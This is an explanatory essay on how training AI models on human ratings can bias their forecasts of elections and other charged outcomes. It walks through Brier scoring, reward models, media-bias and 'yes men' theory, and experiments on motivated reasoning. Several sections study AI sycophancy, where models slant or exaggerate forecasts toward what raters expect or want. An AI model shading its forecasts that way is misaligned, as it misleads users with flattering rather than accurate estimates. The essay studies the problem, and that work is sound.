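# Human feedback on AI predictions about politically or emotionally charged outcomes

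## Forecasts, outcomes and training on human ratings

Companies that build AI models train them partly on human judgement. People compare or grade a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers they rated highly. This is reasonable for a recipe or a summary, since the person who asked can usually tell whether the answer was good. A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, with or without written reasons. Forecasts are harder to judge because people usually rate them before the outcome is known. If the event is an election, a war, a recession or the course of an illness, raters may also have strong beliefs or hopes about it. Their ratings may then reward forecasts they find agreeable over forecasts that prove correct.

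Suppose someone asks an AI model, months before an election, whether party R will win. The model writes two answers, one putting R's chance at 40% and the other at 65%, and a rater who supports R chooses the second. (A rater is anyone whose judgement of an answer is used in training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.) She may have already believed that R would probably win, and so expected a forecast like 65%. She may have had no such belief and simply wanted 65% to be the forecast. Or she may have read both answers carefully and found the reasoning behind 65% more convincing. The training procedure receives only her choice, which is the same in all three cases.

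### Resolution and scoring

"Will party R win the election?" is too vague to score. Winning could mean getting the most votes, the most seats or a place in government, and a party can achieve one without the others. A proper forecast question names the event, the deadline and the source that will determine the answer. An example is "Will R win more seats than any other party, according to the count that the electoral commission publishes by the end of the year?" A question resolves when it is answered yes or no under rules its author fixed in advance, which can happen before the deadline. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question dated 12 December 2023, on whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. It resolved yes on 14 March 2024. Even experienced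 question writers have some of their questions annulled. Metaculus, a platform on which people and AI systems compete at forecasting, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems.

After resolution, scoring is arithmetic. The Brier score is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If R wins, the 65% answer scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 and the 40% answer scores 0.36. If R loses, the scores are 0.4225 and 0.16. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a natural mark for knowing nothing. (The squaring matters: under this rule forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.)

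A single result is weak evidence of which forecast was better, though. Suppose R would win 45 of 100 elections held under the same conditions. The 40% answer is then the better forecast, and over the hundred elections it would average 0.25, against 0.2875 for the 65% answer. Yet the 65% answer gets the better score in the 45 elections that R wins. So even a rater who could wait for the count would learn only a little about which answer was the better forecast. Lee and colleagues put this noise first among the difficulties of training models to forecast.

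Calibration measures how closely the probabilities in a set of forecasts match how often the events happen. Events given 70%, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. If a model gives 65% to forty events and twenty-six of them happen, its calibration at that level is perfect. If only twenty happen, it has overstated their chances by 15 points. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In the spring tournament at Metaculus, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes. Anyone who had answered 33% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22, without knowing which events were likely. A rater comparing two answers cannot judge calibration, because measuring it takes dozens of resolved forecasts.

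### From a choice to a reward

The usual method of training on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model.

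The preferences normally come in pairs. The model writes two answers to one prompt and a rater picks the better. To turn picks into numbers, developers assume that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes out in a form equivalent to:

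P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60 of 100 raters prefer the 65% election answer to the 40% one, the formula fits when the reward for 65% is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An even split would give a difference of zero, and 73 votes for 65% would give a difference of about 1. Adding 5 to both rewards would not change the predicted votes, because the formula uses only the difference between them. No point on the reward scale therefore stands for "true" or "well calibrated".

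The same 0.41 could result if 60 raters weighed the polls and judged 65% the sounder estimate, or if 60 raters supported R, 40 opposed it, and everyone voted for the number they liked better. The formula does not distinguish accuracy from appeal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the reward represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotator is using.

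Developers seldom have 100 votes on one pair, and they need rewards for answers that nobody has rated, so they train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it so that the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice, so the training is logistic regression on reward differences. If the data contain few election forecasts, the reward model extrapolates, scoring them by whatever pattern it learned from other answers, and the comparisons do not determine what that pattern should be.

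In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to raise the score. Without a constraint, this tends to push the model towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for shifting a forecast from 40% to 65% is the same whether the evidence supports the shift or only the raters do. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives DPO from the same penalised objective, so the raters' choices influence the model just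 as much.

Lambert regards training on human ratings as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and distinguishes it from a newer stage that uses rewards a computer can verify, as in mathematics. A forecast can be verified this way only once it resolves, and until then it belongs with style and preference.

### What a rater can go on before the vote

The rater in the example can react to the number, tone and confidence of each answer. If she supports R, she can like 65% and dislike 40% without reading anything else. The tone may be warm or dry about her party's prospects, and the same 65% can come with a flat assertion or a paragraph of hedges. But 65% is also further from an even chance than 40%, so a rater who merely likes decisive answers would choose it even if she supported the other side. Researchers who want to show that partisanship drives the choice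 have to rule this out, for instance by swapping the parties' names.

Judging a forecast by its written reasons is difficult because the same reasons can fit more than one probability. The standard instructions that Metaculus gives its own AI forecasters call for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes, and only then a probability. This routine is sensible, but it gives the reader a plausible story for either outcome, and the final figure could often be changed from 40% to 65% without the rest reading any worse. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that a coherent chain of steps may not support its conclusion, and that this is particularly hard to detect in forecasting because the true outcome is still unknown.

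Checking the facts gives a rater only limited help in choosing between the two answers. Suppose both correctly cite the same recent polls, which show R level with its main rival. The 40% answer gives more weight to a history of late swings against R, and the 65% answer gives more to an improving economy. Every factual claim in both can be true, because they disagree about how much each consideration should count, which a rater can't look up. A factual error would be a fair reason to mark an answer down, but a forecast that relies on one wrong date can still be the more accurate one. A diligent rater might look up a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as a pooled probability. If the market stood at 55%, she would have some grounds for preferring 65% to 40%, but she would have replaced her own judgement with that of the bettors. Her ratings may well improve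 as a result, but they would no longer really be what developers mean by human preference.

Who the rater is also matters, because chatbot users should have a personal stake in the outcome more often than paid annotators do. Annotators compare pairs of answers under written guidelines, mostly on prompts that other people wrote. An annotator in Nairobi who compares forecasts of a Dutch election may not care who wins. A user typically sees one answer to her own question and may rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People tend to ask about outcomes that affect them, as when voters ask about their own election or patients about their own prognosis. Annotators can have a stake too, when a prompt concerns their own country or something that affects their relatives.

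An annotator who sees forecasts of 40% and 65% side by side at least learns that another number is defensible, while a user who sees only 40% and a thumbs-up button can compare the forecast only with what she believed or hoped beforehand. Because the Bradley–Terry formula models a choice between two answers, it does not directly apply to a single thumbs-up. A developer can instead train a model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up.

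### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI forecasts now rival those of skilled people, so all this matters more than it would if they were poor. ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions from prediction markets and public databases whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. Its index adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for answering 50% to everything. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave the standings in October: 68.9 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general language models without special tuning. Someone would score 68.9, which is far from perfect, by giving 68.9% to everything that then happened and 31.1%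 to everything that did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and that the statistical method for comparing them with current forecasts grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection forcefully, and although Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters, the objection is sound.

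Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, and the result is much the same. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the lead had been 20 points. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened, so a lead of 20 is like one team giving the actual outcome 65% and the other 53%, and a lead of 0.26 is like 65% against 64.8%. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every AI system.

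The leading systems give a language model access to news searches and combine several forecasts. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot the question about party R is probably using something closer to the general models at 61, which raters' choices shape most directly. Even a small bias can make forecasts less accurate. Shifting a well-calibrated forecast by d adds d² to its expected Brier score, so a shift of ten percentage points towards what raters like would add 0.01. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, estimated that language models were improving by about 0.016 a year. On those figures, a ten-point shift would undo about seven months of progress, and a five-point shift about two.

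## Why unbiased raters favour forecasts they already expect

The rater who chose 65% over 40% may have picked the forecast she expected or the one she wanted. An expected forecast matches what a rater already believes will happen, while a wanted forecast predicts the outcome she hopes for, whatever she believes. For a confident supporter of R, the 65% answer is both, so she would choose it for either reason.

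A pessimistic supporter is more informative. She hopes R will win, but she has followed the polls and puts its chance at about 35%. She therefore expects a forecast near 40% but would prefer 65%. If she chooses 40%, hope did not drive her choice. Choosing 65% would rule out expectation but would not prove that hope drove her, because the written reasons may have persuaded her. An opponent who fears that R will win is informative in the same way, since he expects roughly 65% but does not want it.

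Favouring a forecast because one expects it to be true is not necessarily a bias, unlike favouring it because one hopes it is true. A rater who has no stake in an election, wants only to choose the more accurate forecast and follows the rules of probability exactly can still have good reason to give the expected forecast a higher rating.

### What a report reveals about its source

The argument comes from the economics of news. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, set out to explain why news outlets slant their reports towards their audience's beliefs even when the audience wants only the truth. In their model the world is in one of two states, R or L, which can stand here for party R winning or losing. A source reports one or the other, and four numbers describe the situation:

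- θ (theta) is the audience's prior, the probability it gives to R before reading anything.
- λ (lambda) is the probability that the source is of high quality, which means that it always knows the true state and reports it.
- π (pi) is the probability that a normal source, meaning any other source, has the right information.
- μ (mu) is the probability that the audience later learns the truth.

Let θ be 0.65, π 0.75 and λ 0.2. Suppose for the moment that normal sources are honest and that the truth never comes out. The audience then expects a high-quality source to report R 65% of the time. It expects a normal source to report R with probability 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575, because errors turn more true R's into L's than the reverse. Bayes' rule gives:

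P(high quality, after a report of R) = (0.2 × 0.65) / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.575) ≈ 22%

P(high quality, after a report of L) = (0.2 × 0.35) / (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.425) ≈ 17%

The audience started at 20%, so the expected report raised its opinion of the source and the unexpected one lowered it. This happens even though no reader misread anything or cared who won, because mistakes make up a larger share of reports of unlikely things. On these figures, 38% of a normal source's L reports are wrong, against 15% of its R reports. The effect grows with the strength of the prior, and at θ = 0.9 the two ratings would be 24% and 8%. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a plain-language account of the research, gives the extreme example of a newspaper that reports a sighting of Elvis in Central Park, where readers change their opinion of the newspaper rather than their beliefs about Elvis.

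The same arithmetic applies when a reader has to choose between two sources that contradict each other. Suppose one reports R and the other, working independently, reports L. At least one of them is wrong, so her opinion of both falls, to about 16% for the source that reported R and 9% for the other. The ratio between those figures is 65 to 35, the same as her prior odds. She should therefore always pick the source she agrees with, even though the odds in its favour are modest.

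Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 2002 Pew Research Center survey that fits this pattern. Nearly 30% of self-described conservatives thought they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with under 15% of liberals. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to trust National Public Radio. But conservatives presumably both expected and welcomed much of what Fox reported, so the survey, like the confident supporter's vote, can't separate the effect of expecting a claim from the effect of wanting it to be true.

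### How sources respond, and what stops them

A normal source that wants to look like a high-quality one now has a reason to shade the truth. If its information favours L, it can report R anyway and gain a little standing. It can't do this every time, because the audience understands the temptation. If normal sources always reported R, a report of L could come only from a high-quality source, and L would become the more impressive report. The two forces balance when a normal source reports R exactly as often as a high-quality one would, which is 65% of the time. Honesty yields only 57.5%. The missing 7.5 points have to come out of the 42.5% of occasions on which the source's information favours L, so the share of those occasions on which it misreports is

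(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π] = 0.075 / 0.425 ≈ 18%

Distortion increases with the audience's confidence, with the share rising from about 5% at θ = 0.55 to 43% at θ = 0.8. Better information reduces the share, to 8% if π rises to 0.9. The share does not depend on λ, the audience's initial opinion of the source, so even a slight chance that a source is excellent creates the full temptation to distort.

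Nobody benefits from this. Once the balance holds, either report leaves the audience's opinion at 20%, where it began, and the normal source's accuracy has fallen from 75% to about 73%. The source is now right 79% of the time when R is the true state but only 62% of the time when L is, so the audience loses accuracy only when its own expectation was wrong.

The prospect that the truth will come out restrains a source. If the audience learns the true state, its opinion of an honest source rises to 25% if the source was right and falls to zero if it was wrong, whether or not the report was expected. A source with information favouring L then does best to report L, as long as it still thinks L is more likely. If the truth comes out only with probability μ, the source weighs the gain from agreeing with its audience against the risk of being shown wrong. Distortion shrinks as μ rises and stops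 above a threshold below 100%. If the source's payoff is proportional to the audience's opinion of it, the formulas give a threshold of about 28% for a source that began with even odds on R and L. The threshold is about 46% for a source that shares the audience's 65% belief in R, because information favouring L convinces that source less.

A divided audience can have the same effect as disclosure. If half the readers think R is 65% likely and the other half think L is 65% likely, whatever a source gains with one group by slanting its reports, it loses with the other. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that the source will then report honestly. This requires both groups to read the same source. If each group has its own outlet, the two outlets can end up slanting in opposite directions.

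### Weather, football and company earnings

If the theory is right, forecasts should be least biased where the outcome is known soonest. Weather is the obvious case, and Gentzkow and Shapiro cite studies in which rain followed forecasts of a 20% chance about 20% of the time. They concede that weather also differs because people act on the forecast at once and are worse off if it is wrong. They therefore examined sport, where results come quickly but the stakes are low for most readers. They looked at the American football picks of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000, allowing for the betting odds on each game. The editors picked the Giants more often than the average team but the Jets less often, whereas editors trying to please local fans would have picked both too often. Six *Boston Globe* experts, in picks made between 1983 and 1994, favoured the local Patriots somewhat more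 than the average team, but the Patriots were not the team they favoured most.

This support is weak because it comes from only three local teams, with no slow-resolving predictions by the same writers for comparison. The football test is also aimed at a rival theory, that newspapers tell readers what they want to hear. New York fans hoped for wins, but they may not have expected their teams to do better than the odds implied. If they didn't, the theory of expected reports would also predict no slant.

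Forecasts of company earnings offer a closer comparison, since the same profession makes them under varying conditions. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite Lim's finding that analysts were more over-optimistic about small firms and firms with volatile earnings, and other studies in which the bias shrank as the earnings announcement approached. These findings make it plausible that early disclosure of outcomes reduces forecasters' bias, because errors are harder to detect when earnings are volatile and come to light quickly when the announcement is near. They don't show that analysts were slanting their forecasts towards readers' expectations, and Lim's own explanation was that analysts flatter companies to get information from them.

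### A Bayesian reading of the death-penalty experiment

Psychologists had long treated harsher judgement of unwelcome evidence as a failing. In the best-known experiment, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), 48 undergraduates, some of whom supported the death penalty and some of whom opposed it, read about two purported studies of whether it deters crime. One study found that it did and the other found that it did not. Both groups found the procedures and results of the study that confirmed their belief more convincing, and both reported that their views had hardened.

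Gentzkow and Shapiro observe that Bayesian readers who were unsure how good the studies were would produce the same ratings. A student with sound reasons to think the death penalty deters should doubt a study that finds otherwise, just as a physicist doubts an undergraduate's measurement of the speed of light when it comes out too high. In their two-state model, however, this doubt does not harden views. A reader who initially puts R at 65% and sees one report for R and one for L, from sources she trusted equally at first, ends up trusting the first source more but still puts R at 65%.

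Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that the hardening is also consistent with unbiased evaluation. It may be less common than the experiment's fame suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up, found that moderate views became more extreme after mixed evidence only infrequently. The dispute matters little for training on human ratings, because developers collect judgements of answers and never ask how far a rater's own views have moved, and the lopsided judgements in the finding can be explained without bias.

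Noor and Yang (2026) give a more general version of the Bayesian reading in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. Their reader gives some weight to the official account of where a piece of information came from and the rest to an alternative, then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. An email in which a work acquaintance asks for money is so improbable that she gives more weight to the possibility of a scam. Experimenters can test for this kind of doubt. A reader with complete trust cares only how much likelier a signal is in one state than in another, so a signal with probabilities of 40% and 20% in the two states should change her beliefs exactly as much as one with 4% and 2%. A doubtful reader finds the rarer signal suspicious. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed in which making a signal proportionally rarer changed people's average beliefs.

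None of this shows that the students in 1979 were reasoning well. Supporters of the death penalty may have wanted it to deter crime, as well as believing that it did. To separate the effects of wanting and believing, an experimenter has to give people a motive without changing what they have reason to believe.

### Yes men

In the theory of media bias, sources conform in order to look competent. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, instead derived conformity from the way firms pay people when nobody can measure their results. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the core of the argument. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and wants an employee to work hard at finding a better one. If no one will ever learn the true figure, she can check his estimate only against her own, so she pays him more the closer his is to hers.

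If a forecaster is paid for matching a rater's estimate and has no idea what she thinks, he does best by reporting his own best guess at the truth, because the truth is all their two estimates have in common. But suppose his research points to 40% and he picks up a hint that her estimate is nearer 65%. The pay scheme now rewards him for reporting a figure somewhere in between, and for spending time finding out what she thinks instead of studying the question. If she takes his report at face value, she will mistake part of her own opinion for independent confirmation.

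Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to forgo incentive pay so that their employees stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, analysed firms that rank employees against one another, as a rater does when choosing the better of two AI answers, and found that this competition can itself push employees to agree too much with preconceived notions.

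Overcoming Bias objects that Prendergast's theory does not account for real yes men, whose bosses usually make their opinions known. Under the theory, a boss who wanted honest work would keep quiet until the report was in, because stating an opinion first would be self-defeating. People who use chatbots often state their opinions first. Someone who asks "R is going to win, isn't it?" reveals their estimate before the chatbot answers. An annotator who rates answers to a neutrally worded question reveals less, though the model can still learn from training what annotators as a group tend to believe.

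### From newspaper readers to AI raters

How much of this applies to RLHF depends on which of the premises still hold. Newspapers and employees anticipate how a report will be received and adjust it accordingly. Ratings can slant a language model towards expected forecasts during training even if the model anticipates nothing and has no motive. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, instead treat the company as the planner, since it decides during training how its model will turn evidence into answers and has a reputation to protect.

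The problem is no milder without a planner. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, distortion settles at 18% because readers know that normal sources slant, and they discount reports of R until slanting no longer benefits the source. Raters don't know this about an AI model that is still changing. If they keep rating reports of R at 22% and reports of L at 17%, switching from L to R always earns a higher rating, and any limit has to come from something other than the ratings, such as the penalty for departing from the starting model. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of how far an AI model would drift.

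Reputation in the ordinary sense is mostly absent too, since annotators seldom follow one source over time. But a rater can infer quality from a single report if answers vary in quality and the rater can't tell directly which are good. If a forecasting system finds the decisive poll on one run and misses it on the next, λ can stand for the share of runs that went well. Chatbot users, who return to the same product for months, are closer to newspaper readers and may eventually see which forecasts came true. But if they press the thumbs-up button on the day they get the answer, μ is zero for that rating, and a developer would have to train on revealed outcomes to raise it.

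The most troublesome assumption is that a report can take only two values. An election forecast can be any number from 0 to 100%, and Cheng and Reshidi show that this can reverse the conclusion. In their model, a source with poor information knows this and stays close to what everyone already believes, while a well-informed source departs from it, so a large departure becomes a sign of quality. In one of their examples, the best source puts 97% of the weight on its own evidence, while the evidence of the company's model deserves only 30% on the topic in question. If users never checked, the company would do best to exaggerate every departure from the user's expectation by a factor of 1.8. If users checked a quarter of answers at random, the factor would be about 1.2.

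Raters may, however, expect bad forecasts to be erratic rather than close to the consensus. Suppose a rater believes the right figure for R is about 65%, with a standard deviation of ten points. Half the answers she sees have errors with a standard deviation of five points and half have errors with a standard deviation of twenty, and she doesn't know which are which. If all three distributions are normal, an answer of 65% should raise her confidence that it is one of the good ones from 50% to 67%, and an answer of 40% should lower it to 23%. Agreement with her estimate is therefore evidence of quality if poor answers are erratic, but if they stay close to the consensus, it is evidence that the answer adds nothing. Raters in a hurry may skip this reasoning and read 65% as "R will win" and 40% as "R will lose", which brings back the two-way report and the preference that goes with it.

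Raters who check surprising forecasts more than expected ones can end up favouring the expected ones, even where bold forecasts would otherwise be rewarded. When Cheng and Reshidi let the rate of checking rise from zero for wholly unsurprising answers towards a quarter for surprising ones, about 85% of the model's assessments were closer to the user's expectation than its evidence warranted. In their setup a check reveals the truth, which no rater can look up before an election. She can still check an unexpected forecast for factual errors and accept an expected one unchecked, so that any errors she finds count only against the unexpected forecast.

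Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, apply this kind of reasoning to the pairwise comparison of chatbots. In their model, a human judge with some background knowledge wants to pick the chatbot that has the information a question calls for over one that has none. She can sometimes rule an answer out, but when both look plausible she has no way to choose between them. If she then tosses a coin, the uninformed chatbot does best with safe answers near the middle of what she might believe. If she instead leans towards the less expected answer, by just enough to make up for its being ruled out more often, safe answers lose their advantage and the informed chatbot does best by reporting the truth. For a judge with fairly vague knowledge, this means choosing the less expected answer between 50% and 78% of the time, depending on how surprising it is.

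The rule applies only where the judge is indifferent, so she gives up nothing by following it, but this makes it hard to use for elections. A rater can use background knowledge to reject a false claim about Roman history, but not to rule out a 40% chance that R will win. If her prior is 65%, she is seldom indifferent between 40% and 65%, so choosing the 40% forecast would usually mean voting against her own judgement. The theory also assumes that one of the two chatbots is better informed, but developers often draw both answers from the same model with the same information.

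The last premise is the prior, and ratings of this kind are only as good as the raters' knowledge of the subject. If R really does win 65% of such elections, the raters are right that sources reporting R are high quality 22% of the time and those reporting L 17% of the time, and a developer who used these ratings to choose between sources would choose slightly better ones. If R wins only 35% of such elections, the two percentages are swapped and the raters favour the worse sources.

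That matters more as the forecasters improve. The best AI systems already outscore ordinary people, so when one disagrees with a typical rater, the rater is more often the one who should reconsider. A rater who knew this would largely stop marking down single answers for being unexpected. With π at 0.95, she would rate a report of R at about 20% and a report of L at about 19%. Better sources don't reduce her preference for the expected answer when she chooses between two contradictory reports. One is wrong however good both sources usually are, and if she has no other reason to prefer either, her odds remain 65 to 35 in favour of the one she expected.

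## Motivated reasoning about forecasts people want to be true

Before the 2012 US presidential election, 97% of Barack Obama's supporters predicted that Obama would win, and 78% of Mitt Romney's supporters predicted that Romney would. *Calling "Gevald"* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2024) cites these figures from earlier research. Most of Romney's supporters were wrong, but the figures don't show that hope misled them, because they may have followed different news or trusted different polls than Obama's supporters did.

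Motivated reasoning means processing information in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. A review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, contrasts the wish to get an answer right with the wish to reach a particular answer, and notes that a person can have both at once. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, adds that the process is unconscious. If hope leads a supporter of party R to choose a 65% forecast over a 40% one, she sincerely thinks the 65% forecast is better.

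Kahan locates the bias in one term of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. An unbiased reader estimates this ratio independently of her wishes. A motivated reader's political leanings influence her estimate, so she gives an encouraging poll more weight than an equally good discouraging one. She may also accept an AI's forecast at a glance if it gives her preferred outcome a 65% chance, but search it for mistakes if it gives 40%.

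Her choice could also come from a strong prior, which would lead her to 65% even if she dreaded an R victory. An inattentive rater may pick whichever answer is easier to read. A rater can also answer expressively, picking 65% to show support for her party even though she thinks 40% is about right. These causes call for different remedies. For example, paying for accuracy gives an expressive rater a reason to report her actual belief, but a motivated rater already believes she is choosing the more accurate forecast.

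One way to separate wanting from believing is to measure both. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of a fictitious study whose results only some of them knew. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased judgements. But supporting a policy may lead people to believe it works, and vice versa, so the two measurements are not fully independent.

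Little's *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that in a natural model of motivated belief, every motivated reasoner has a "fully Bayesian equivalent", an unbiased person with a different prior who would hold identical beliefs after any piece of news. Comparing how supporters of two parties respond to the same news therefore can't show whether either side is reasoning from its wishes.

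### Thaler's experiment

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) dealt with differing priors by tailoring each message to its recipient. In one question, Thaler told subjects that the US rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008, before Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016. Thaler assumed that Republicans would want the answer to be high and Democrats would want it to be low. Subjects gave their median guess, the number they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. The answer was 53. Subjects who preferred the Republican Party guessed 56 on average, and those who preferred the Democratic Party guessed 50.

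A computer then randomly chose either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, without telling the subject which. The subject received a message from that source saying only that the answer was greater or less than her guess. If she had guessed 56 and the correct answer was lower, the message would read "less" from True News and "greater" from Fake News. She then rated the chance, in tenths, that the message came from True News.

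A Bayesian should learn nothing about the source from either message. True News sends "greater" if the answer is above 56, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 56. The subject has just given each of these a probability of one half, so by her own estimate both sources are equally likely to send "greater", and the same is true of "less". In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news, readers who gave R a 65% chance had good reason to trust a source that reported R. Thaler's method removes that reason by, in effect, resetting the 65% to 50% for every subject on every question.

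Thaler writes the subject's rating as a sum of log odds:

logit P(T | x) = logit p + ln[P(x | T) / P(x | F)] + φ[m(T, x) − m(F, x)]

T and F stand for the message x having come from True News or Fake News, p is the prior probability of True News, and logit p is ln[p / (1 − p)]. The function m measures how much the subject would like each possibility to be true, and φ (phi) measures how susceptible she is to such wishes. For a Bayesian, φ is zero. The middle term, ln(0.5/0.5), is also zero, so a Bayesian's rating stays at p whatever the message. If a subject trusts "greater" more than "less", the difference has to come from the motive term. Ordinary errors of reasoning, such as underusing new evidence or relying too much on the prior, don't produce it, because they give the wrong weight to the first two terms, which are the same for both messages.

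Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed the attention and comprehension checks, and the main analysis used the 897 who rated one party above the other. They answered nine political questions, on subjects such as refugees, climate change and gun laws, and some neutral ones, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. On the political questions, they thought messages that favoured their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not (standard error 0.6), and the difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine. Trust in messages on neutral questions fell in between, so subjects seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little.

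The average rating on political questions was 57%, which puts welcome messages at about 62% and unwelcome ones at about 53%. In the equation, wanting a message to be true had roughly the same effect as weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, whereas a Bayesian would not have treated that desire as evidence.

Subjects also trusted false messages 6.0 points more than true ones. This makes sense if past motivated reasoning had already pushed their guesses in the direction they liked. For example, if a Republican who prefers a higher answer guesses 56 when the answer is 53, the false message is "greater", which matches her preference, and the true message is "less". On neutral questions, where subjects had no reason to lean either way, they did not trust false messages more.

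Half the subjects could revise their guess after reading the message, and they followed messages that favoured their party more often than messages that did not. Thaler uses this to argue against expressive answering, since someone who only wanted to state the party line could have done so in her first guess and would have no reason to revise it. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because a subject who enjoys supporting her party might do so in both guesses. Thaler's argument is strengthened by the fact that the party difference in revisions nearly vanished after accounting for how much each subject trusted the message, which suggests that subjects acted on the trust they reported.

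Subjects could also earn money for accurate ratings. For a rating a, a subject earned 100(1 − (1 − a)²) points if the source was True News and 100(1 − a²) if it was Fake News, which is the Brier score subtracted from 1 and multiplied by 100. The bias persisted despite this payment, but the payment gave them little reason to avoid it. A subject who rates a message at 60% when the evidence supports 50% loses one point on average. A perfect score of 100 points gave a 10% chance of a $10 bonus, so one point was worth at most about a cent. The experiment doesn't show whether larger payments would shrink the bias.

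Thaler registered this experiment in May 2020, almost two years after running it, so a replication that he registered in advance deserves particular attention. It took place in July 2019 and included 982 people with a party preference. They again trusted messages more when the messages favoured their party, and trusted false messages more than true ones. But the party gap was smaller, at 7.1 points on questions worded exactly as before and 3.5 points on the others, some of which covered new topics. The gap was not statistically significant on crime under Obama, gender and mathematics, or media bias. For a new political question, between 3.5 and 7 points is a safer guess than 9.

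### Objections and failures to find the effect

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two standard experiments in this field can't isolate a political motive. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary its conclusion to suit one party or the other. In the other, they keep the information fixed and vary which party endorses it. Both designs change more than whether the subject wants the information to be true. A different conclusion may also fit her prior beliefs better or worse, and an endorsement from a party whose judgement she trusts is itself evidence.

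A developer who tested AI raters by swapping the parties' names in a pair of election forecasts would have the same problem, because a party's supporters usually hope it will win and also rate its chances more highly than other people do.

Thaler replies that his design avoids the problem because it gives a Bayesian nothing to infer. This holds only if subjects' guesses are their medians. Suppose a Republican hastily guesses 56, then thinks again and sees a 55% chance that the answer is higher. She should then rate "greater" at 55% and "less" at 45%, a ten-point gap that motive did not cause at that stage. If subjects consistently guessed slightly too far from their party's side, that would be enough to produce the whole result. Thaler considers this possibility and finds no sign that subjects thought longer about welcome messages. They spent 14.6 seconds on those pages and 14.8 on the unwelcome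 ones. He adds that if thinking again moves people towards what their party would like, the explanation overlaps with motivated reasoning anyway. That seems right to me only when thinking again brings no new evidence, as was the case here.

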